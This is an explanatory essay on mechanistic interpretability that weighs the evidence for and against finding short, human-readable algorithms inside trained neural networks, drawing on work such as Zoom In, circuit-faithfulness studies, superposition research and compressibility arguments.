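# Should We Expect Clean, Human-Legible Algorithms Inside Trained Neural Networks?

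## What it means to find an algorithm inside a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic units, with adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Neural networks recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a network's design, supply data and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good, without writing out the rules the network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work backwards from a trained network's behaviour to the internal parts and steps that cause it. In some small networks, they have recovered a procedure that a person could write down in a few lines. They disagree about whether most trained networks, especially large ones, contain such procedures, and part of the disagreement is over what would count as finding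 one.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. Neurons form layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs.

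Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies over a transformed mix of their information. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks contain the neurons and process each token's list separately. Both heads and blocks add their output to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that, apart from a rescaling step, the stream after any layer equals the token's initial encoding plus everything that heads and blocks have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask what a single head or block contributed to a prediction.

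Training starts from random weights. The usual procedure, gradient descent, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this over a great deal of data. Developers need only design this process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). But researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, which they cannot do for a brain. For this reason, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity, not opacity.

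### Reading an algorithm off the weights

Consider a network whose job is to return |x|, the size of a number without its sign. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first neuron has an input weight of 1, the second has an input weight of −1, and both have an output weight of 1. For x = −0.7, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7, so the sum is 0.7. Anyone who sees the four weights can state the algorithm, which keeps a positive number, flips the sign of a negative one, and adds the two results. They can also be sure that it works for every number without testing any.

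Training does find this solution, at least when the network has enough neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with six hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) to return the absolute values of three separate numbers. It learned one "positive" and one "negative" neuron for each number, as in the formula. The weights differed from the formula only in scale, which doesn't affect the result because doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight cancel out. The team then gave a network 100 numbers and only 40 hidden neurons, though the formula would need 200. When the inputs were almost always zero, every neuron handled a mixture of numbers. The network still approximated the absolute values usefully, but it was no longer possible to read the formula off one pair of neurons at a time.

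### Goal, algorithm, implementation

David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was the cash register, whose goal is addition. The rules of arithmetic explain what shoppers expect of it, such as a total that does not depend on the order of the items, but they do not determine the method. One machine might add decimal digits from the right and carry, another might work in binary, and either method could run on gears or transistors.

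Squaring x and taking the positive square root computes |x|, just as the two ReLUs do. Because the outputs are identical, no one can distinguish the two algorithms by testing inputs and outputs.

Researchers know a good deal about the outer two levels of a neural network. People write the training objective, and it can support predictions about a model's behavior without any knowledge of how the model works inside. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes one such prediction, that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The implementation is matrix multiplication on computer chips, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi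 (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "we know essentially all there is to know formally" about it. The dispute over legible algorithms concerns the middle level.

Researchers don't entirely agree on where the algorithmic level begins and ends. Ku and colleagues place the study of circuits at the implementation level, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a match between an explanation's steps and a network's layers as algorithmic. Where the line is drawn can change whether networks count as running the same algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier analyses of networks that do clock arithmetic disagreed about the circuits, although the networks shared a more abstract procedure.

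### What researchers look for, and how

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or a positive tone in a review. Researchers also use the word for the internal component that carries this information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the double usage to a confusion between the vehicle of a representation (the component) and its content (the property).

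A tuning curve, the oldest way to find out what a unit represents, plots how strongly the unit responds as one property of the input varies. A neuroscientist might plot a brain cell's firing rate against the angle of a line on a screen. Ablation tests what a part does by removing or silencing it and seeing what changes. In an artificial network, this usually means replacing the part's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Neuroscientists call an ablation a lesion, as do researchers who have tried the method on a microprocessor.

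A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. The circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically account for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

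Single neurons are often poor building blocks for describing a network's algorithm because one neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

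### Five tests of a legible algorithm

A legible algorithm is a step-by-step account of a network's computation that is short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to predict what the network does. That definition bundles together several demands:

- Short: a person can follow the account from start to finish.
- Faithful: its steps match the ones the network takes.
- Complete: it leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour.
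- Unique: the evidence rules out rival accounts that would fit equally well.
- Predictive: it is right about inputs that nobody used in building it.

The ReLU account of |x| passes all five tests in the six-neuron network. Few accounts of anything larger do, and the tests can conflict. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful and predictive, but useless to a reader. A minimal explanation is easier to read, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it may omit variables that matter only on rare inputs, which in safety work may be the inputs of most concern.

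Neuron labels show that an account of a network can be short and plausible but predict poorly. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a one-line description for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to simulate the neuron's activations on ten text excerpts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 descriptions, sampled from the top-scoring 0.6%, on new sentences. When a sentence contained something the description covered, the neuron fired 64% of the time on average. The description covered half of the cases in which the neuron fired. A "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence, did not fire on "Thursday" in another, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

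The high scores came from the choice of excerpts. Five contained the neuron's strongest activations, and the other five were random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but a random excerpt will hardly ever contain "2001", so the label will very probably get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the labels implied.

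Sparse autoencoder features can have the same problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an earlier method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label failed to activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that has appeared only once. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads copy a name to the output, and others steer the copying away from the repeated name. Backup heads take over the copying if a researcher ablates the main ones. An incomplete account that left out the backups could match the model's normal outputs and still be wrong about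 what ablation would do. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit on faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and reported that the results supported it but also pointed to gaps.

One of those gaps is large. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) held everything outside the circuit at average values and compared the circuit's choice between the two names with the full model's. Where the model was right, the circuit agreed 99.5% of the time. Where the model was wrong, the circuit made the same mistake only 15.2% of the time and otherwise gave the correct answer. The circuit is therefore a good account of how to do the task, but it doesn't explain most of GPT-2 small's failures. Average scores hide this because the model rarely fails, with only 225 errors in one test set of 26,000 sentences.

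Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits fail to reproduce the model's errors only because errors are close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. They compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, and every circuit they tried on this task still reproduced the errors less often. Restoring omitted parts narrowed the gap. Adding 63 entries, each a particular head at a particular position in the sentence, raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh sentences, with almost no loss elsewhere, but it made the circuit considerably longer.

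The original circuit also goes wrong in cases other than errors. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found ordinary inputs from the same task, including sentences with a romantic setting, on which the circuit's output was far from the model's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. Describing the six-neuron network as squaring and taking roots would give the right outputs but get every step wrong. Most published scores measure behavioural faithfulness, and they vary with the test procedure. By one common measure, Wang and colleagues' circuit recovers 96% of the model's average preference for the right name if the researcher replaces the other heads' activations with averages, but 64% if the replacements come from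 sentences with three different names. A similar problem arises with explanations that score the importance of each input feature. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that any two of three example criteria can rank the same pair of these explanations in opposite orders.

Uniqueness is the test that researchers most easily forget, because finding one account that fits does not show whether others would fit too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for alternatives and found them at every stage: several circuits that reproduce one behaviour, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that align with one network.

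There is no standard list of tests. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions, including stability (whether a finding survives a change of random seed or a rewording of the input) and whether people can understand and use the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, notes that even Wang and colleagues' three criteria are in tension, and that a circuit cannot always satisfy all three.

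### The field's working assumptions

Mechanistic interpretability has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. Simon and colleagues list three working assumptions that many researchers share informally:

1. A network's activations encode the current values of internal variables, which researchers often call features.
2. Successive layers transform and combine these features in structured circuits.
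3. Together, the circuits implement algorithms that people can understand at some level of description.

Simon and colleagues also name four more technical assumptions that guide the choice of methods. Linear representability means features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Locality means a feature or circuit sits in a particular subset of the network's components. Sparsity means each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs. Compositionality means complex computations arise from simpler modules. They want a mathematical theory of training to establish where each assumption holds and where it fails.

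The third working assumption matters most here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a similar assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that the whole project is intractable without it. The third assumption could fail even if the first two hold, because the features and circuits might be too numerous or too entangled for anyone to follow, or because many features might match no human concept, a possibility that Barez and colleagues allow. The qualifier "at some level" also covers very different degrees of understanding, from pseudocode that could run in the network's place to a rough sketch of what its main parts do.

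## The view that legible algorithms are the norm

The most optimistic view is that clean algorithms are typical in trained networks, and that networks look tangled mainly because researchers have used weak tools or misread what they saw. On this view, a network's parts, such as its neurons and the connections between them, usually have a meaning that a person can state, and together they form an algorithm that a person can follow from input to output. Most of the evidence concerns the parts rather than the whole algorithm.

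### Features, circuits and universality

The view's best-known statement comes from an essay about one image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They had expected a mess. They reported instead that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", and they made three claims:

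1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." By a feature they meant a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons and often just one neuron.
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." Researchers can rigorously study and understand these circuits, as they can the features.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called this universality.

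They presented all three claims as speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong.

Their best-supported example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each in one orientation. As the team rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. The weights show that each curve detector takes its main input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Its positive weights from a simpler detector of similar orientation are arranged along a curve, so the neuron adds up evidence, point by point, for a curve in its orientation. Its weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. The team then set all the weights by hand from this description, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

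InceptionV1 contains high-low frequency detectors, neurons that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They seem to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody on the team studying the network had guessed it would contain them, though people might have guessed that an image network would contain curve detectors. InceptionV1 also handles dog heads in a more orderly way than the team expected. Over three layers, separate neurons respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way.

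The essay itself raised the main objection to the first claim. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that no one can consider separately. Olah and colleagues replied that features need not be single neurons, and that researchers might "unfold" a network into purer features or train networks that don't mix them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at unfolding.

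The second claim depends on the idea of a circuit, which still lacks a settled definition. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers have treated the problem of where one circuit ends and another begins as an implementation detail, when it is the source of much of the confusion. Even the curve detectors have many small incoming weights whose role the team did not understand. *Zoom In* argues that circuits can be tested without a perfect definition, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. That is a good defence of particular circuits, but it doesn't show that a whole network divides into them.

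Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks of different designs, but they did not know whether these simple visual features were typical. If universality turned out to be false, their research could continue, but it would have to concentrate on a few important models, and much of the work might need repeating whenever those models changed.

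### Why training might produce compact algorithms

Training rewards a network for correct outputs, not readability, so those who expect readable structure need a reason to expect it. The usual argument starts from generalisation, a network's success on inputs that were not in its training data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with random labels. The network memorised nearly all the labels but learned nothing that helped with new pictures. The same design generalised well when the labels were real. It could have memorised the real labels too, so something about the combination of training and real data must have led to a different kind of solution.

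Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the difference in terms of compression. Data have structure if a shorter description can generate them, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. On their account, a network generalises to the extent that it learns such structure from its training data, and a good explanation of the network should reveal that structure.

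Consider the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A table of answers for every string of 100 digits would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. A program can do the job with one stored digit, s, which starts at 0, and one rule that it applies to each new digit x:

s ← s XOR x

The rule flips s when x is 1 and leaves it unchanged when x is 0. At the end, s is 1 if the number of 1s was odd. The program is short because it repeats one step, and it works for strings of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*) trained recurrent networks on a version of this task. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. They generalised far beyond their training data, which implies that they had learned an algorithm, because a memorised table would have no entries for sequences longer than any in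 training.

Some researchers extend this reasoning to deep learning in general. They propose that training is a form of program synthesis, a search for a short program that accounts for the data. The theoretical ideal is a scheme that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every program that fits the data and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent reaches similar results with less computation. Some support comes from small networks that first memorise the answers to modular addition problems and later switch to a compact trigonometric method. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* similarly compares the parameters to a compiled program, the architecture to the machine that runs it,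 and interpretability to reverse engineering.

The program-synthesis hypothesis does not explain how discrete programs correspond to continuously varying weights. If a network's weights change gradually from one solution to another, there is no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. The hypothesis also has to explain why training, which takes small local steps, would find short programs when searching for them directly is impractically slow.

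A more serious problem for the optimistic view is that a short program isn't necessarily readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is more compact than the original without being easier to understand. Reusing parts can even make a program harder to read, since a part that serves twenty purposes is harder to label than a part that serves one. Defenders can reply that compiled software is also unreadable until an engineer recovers its variables and subroutines, so a network that looks messy at the level of neurons may still be orderly at some other level. This reply is fair, but it defends a weaker claim, because a person could accept the whole program-synthesis hypothesis and still think that modular addition is a rare case in which the program was easy to read.

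### The argument from access

After many decades of study, neuroscientists still cannot explain how most of the brain works, but Olah argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that artificial networks are much easier to study. Researchers can record an artificial network's responses to millions of inputs without noise and return later to exactly the same neurons. They also have the strengths of its connections, in the form of its weights, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out.

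Experiments are also easier on artificial networks than on brains. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a neuron. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, which helps separate what the neuron detects from what merely tends to accompany it. Researchers can also remove features, as Jacob Hilton and colleagues did in 2020 to blind a game-playing program to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. And because everyone can download the same network, research groups can build directly on each other's work by studying the same neurons, which no two brains share. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector.

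The remaining advantage Olah lists is that image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. He estimates about 1,000 for early vision in InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. This advantage shrinks as networks grow. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 language models has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, based on figures in inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026).

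The other advantages do carry over to large models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, argues that "perfect access" and unlimited experiments should make networks easier to understand than living things, which biologists have made great progress in understanding with much poorer measurements. Goodfire is a start-up whose business depends on this being true, but Ho concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

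Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a paradox here, because understanding "remains elusive" despite all this access. The microprocessor study raises the same concern, since its investigators could inspect and disable every transistor and still failed to explain the chip with standard methods from neuroscience. Defenders can answer that access helps researchers test an explanation once someone has proposed it. A researcher with a wrong theory of InceptionV1's curve detectors can build the circuit by hand and watch it fail, while a neuroscientist with a wrong theory of a circuit may never find out. Perfect access therefore removes some of the reasons for failure in brain science, such as noise and missing data, but it does not supply the right concepts or make the system smaller.

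### The claim that networks are already clean

After *Zoom In*, superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. It was discouraging because, if the features that share a neuron are unrelated, researchers can learn almost nothing about the neuron's role from the things it responds to, and they have to unfold the network before they can study it. Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*, accepted this explanation for years, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) he argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence, and that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks".

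*Zoom In* gave one example of a circuit in superposition. A neuron that detects cars passes its signal to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. The team interpreted this as a form of storage, in which later layers could recover the car signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together. Cammarata now writes that nothing in the later layers reads that combination of neurons, and that to his knowledge no one has published another circuit like it. He blames the disorder in InceptionV1's late layers on problems with its architecture, and says weak tools made the disorder look worse.

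His alternative explanation for most of the remaining cases is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect others, each related to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but watching it during training would show how each led to the next.

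If superposition is the explanation, smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Recursive generalization instead implies that their neurons should cover broader concepts, so that one neuron responds to all cars where a larger network has separate neurons for different kinds. Cammarata reports the second pattern in image networks he trained at several sizes.

People can easily see recursive generalization where it doesn't exist, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, and an observer who already knows both ends will usually find one. The neuron that responds to cats and cars illustrates this risk. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, wrote that it was not responding to anything cats and cars had in common, because the images that activated it most contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it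 responds to a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same report quotes the Stanford researcher Chris Potts, who regards the essay as little more than a hunch.

Cammarata's best defence is that the steps leave a record researchers can check. They can save copies of a network during training and see whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". They can also test whether a description of a neuron predicts when it will fire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to his essay, uses this test.

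Some apparent mixtures disappear when researchers look at a neuron's effect on the model's output instead of the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama language model that is active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

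Elhage and colleagues did produce superposition in toy networks that they could analyse in full, so the dispute is about where it occurs in real networks. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, single neurons could be legible while the signals that pass between them remain hard to read.

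### From legible parts to a legible whole

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a legible algorithm must also include a short account of how they work together on a given input, and a list of correct labels for a million neurons doesn't provide one. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a language model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000. No one could follow an explanation with that many entries, even if each entry were clear.

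An explanation might not need a separate entry for each neuron. A single description covers the whole family of curve detectors, because the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve. Olah and colleagues called such recurring patterns motifs and thought they might eventually matter more than individual circuits. This would support the stronger claim only if the neurons involved in processing a token fell into a manageable number of families. That is easier to imagine in vision, where rotation and reflection produce families, than for neurons that process facts about people and places.

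Hilton, now at the Alignment Research Center, thinks the field is nowhere near this point. He replied to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Cammarata does make a claim about one whole network, calling a version of InceptionV1 that he retrained with architectural improvements "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". That network is an image classifier far smaller than a leading language model, and a feeling of understanding is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The explanation of the curve detectors passed a harder test in 2020, when researchers used it to write the weights by hand and the result still worked. Doing the same for every layer of the retrained network would show whether Cammarata understands the whole network.

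## The view that there is usually no short algorithm to find

Other researchers expect that most trained networks contain no procedure short enough for a person to follow. They argue that a network that performs well in a complicated world must have absorbed much of that complication, so a faithful account of the network would be too long to read, even though anyone can inspect the weights.

### The argument from compressibility

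Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think that people can understand only what they can describe compactly, so they ask how far anyone could compress a trained network.

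Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, despite many instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the rules of good Go play are heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Recognising objects is similar, because much of the relevant knowledge is arbitrary. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a network has to learn them from data and store them.

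As evidence, they note that compression techniques could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. Even the shrunken networks were unreadable. But this figure reflects the techniques of the time and is not a proven limit. A large number of weights also doesn't imply a complicated function, since a network with a million weights can compute |x|.

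Lillicrap and Kording proposed looking for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand. Two later papers use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, to prove narrower results. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must give different outputs from the model on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a shorter explanation that matched the model on every input would itself be a shorter program for computing the same outputs.

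Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the model's performance. Leaving aside small terms, they prove that:

length of a completely faithful explanation + average log perplexity ≥ average complexity of the right output, given the input

Log perplexity is low when the model gives the right output a high probability. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode the right output in about as many bits as the log perplexity. The explanation and the code together specify the output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces it. Suppose that program averages a million bits and the model's log perplexity averages 200,000. The explanation must then contain at least 800,000 bits, or about 100 kilobytes.

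We cannot use the inequality to calculate how long an explanation of any particular chatbot would have to be, because there is no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity. The inequality also applies only to an explanation of everything the model does. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but the method for finding a number in it takes one sentence to describe. Similarly, a network's full behaviour can be incompressible even if many of its parts are simple. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, are simple parts of the kind of network that Lillicrap and Kording thought had no compact description.

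Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao also proves that an explanation covering a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one covering all inputs.

The heavy tail is a bigger problem for explaining a network part by part. If each rule accounts for only a little of the behaviour, a researcher could explain many parts correctly and still be unable to predict what the network will do. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small is a mild example, since it reproduced most of the model's mistakes only after researchers made it considerably longer. Arithmetic in language models may be a stronger example, if it depends on many heuristics that each cover a few inputs.

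Lillicrap and Kording expect good compact models of networks whose task is simple, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. They also allow that someone may eventually find an intermediate language for describing an ImageNet network. Until then, they advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn, because the rules of learning can probably be described much more briefly than the networks they produce.

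### Fitting without rules

A network may also not need a short algorithm. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains and artificial networks succeed by fitting huge numbers of parameters to huge numbers of examples. A new case usually falls among cases the system has already encountered, so the system can interpolate, or estimate the answer from nearby cases, without learning the rule that generated them. The paper calls this direct fit and compares it to evolution, which produces well-adapted animals without understanding the problems they face.

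They demonstrated the idea with a sine wave. Their network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and about 180,600 weights, and they trained it on 10,000 points with x between −5 and 5. On new points in that range, it was as accurate as the sine formula. The network failed on points beyond it, out to −15 and 15. They then replaced the curve outside the original range with a random walk, which no simple formula describes, and retrained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole range. It now predicted new points accurately throughout, while the sine formula failed on most of them.

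Hasson and colleagues think real life is more like the second curve. One of their examples is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which can also recognise people who were not in its training data. They attribute this to the training data's dense coverage of how faces vary, and predict that the network would do poorly on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones. Simulations in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* suggest that direct fit is also a viable way to learn to see.

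Besides data and parameters, direct fit needs a structured world, a suitable training objective, and some constraint that keeps the network's outputs from varying wildly between examples. Hasson and colleagues therefore interpret the random-label experiment differently from defenders of compact algorithms. They conclude that the structure was in the world and that the network could exploit it without representing the underlying rule.

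They warn that a readable rule inside a network may be a by-product of the data. A researcher might find something that looked like a sine function in the sine network, but only because the training points came from one, and the network could not use it to extrapolate. This suggests testing whether a network keeps following the supposed rule outside its training range. Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent networks pass this test, unlike the sine network.

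Researchers disagree about what "outside" means. By one definition, a new example is outside the training data if it falls outside their convex hull, the region containing every weighted average of the training examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that new examples almost never count as interpolation by this definition once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. A small photograph has thousands of dimensions, so if they are right, FaceNet extrapolates nearly every time it processes a new picture.

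In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), Bonnasse-Gahot replies that the relevant space is the one the network constructs. He compressed networks' internal activity into fewer dimensions and found that most test examples then fell inside the hull of the training examples. Better models needed fewer dimensions. But he found that being inside the hull did not seem to be what mattered. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts François Chollet's 2019 suggestion that the relevant interpolation takes place along a latent manifold, a curved surface of lower dimension on which the data lie.

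These replies save direct fit but weaken it. If a network interpolates in a space it has built, then most of what it does is build that space, and "interpolation" doesn't explain how. The theory also becomes hard to refute if researchers can choose the space after seeing where the network succeeds. We would only be redescribing an algorithm if we said that even the one-digit program for detecting an odd number of 1s interpolates on long strings because it never stores anything new.

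Interpolation also doesn't rule out a compact method within the training range. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the internal complexity of small networks typically falls when they switch from memorising to generalising. The modular addition networks make this switch even though the held-out test problems use the same numbers as the training problems.

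*NeuroRule* (2026) evolves a short set of rules to imitate a neural network, and makes a small comparison of the two on three clinical datasets. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on familiar kinds of data, but more accurate on unfamiliar kinds. This fits the idea that networks pick up detail that short rules miss, but extrapolate less well. The rules were also a poor description of the network on unfamiliar data, because they got cases right that the network got wrong.

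Hasson and colleagues accept that direct fit has not explained everything people do. They leave open how fitted parameters give rise to the human ability to find explicit laws and apply them in new situations. The theory is therefore more convincing for recognising faces than for solving an unfamiliar mathematical problem, and large language models now do both kinds of task.

### Studying the whole instead of the parts

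In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott base their scepticism on the study of complex systems. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. Large models also have huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should look for regularities in the system as a whole.

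They also argue that the size of advanced models makes a short explanation unlikely. The weights take up terabytes, far more than the paragraph or so that a person can keep in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any short summary will also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

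The size argument is a reason to doubt that one paragraph could summarise a model, but a person can follow a long program one subroutine at a time. Hinton's remark shows that people could not write the rules in advance, but they might still recognise the rules after a network has learned them. For example, Olah's team was surprised to find high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 but could describe them easily.

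Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The components they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, which suggests that other parts of the model were involved. This is better evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott's view than the failure of saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most. A 2020 study found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. This discredits the maps, but we learn little from it about what the network computes.

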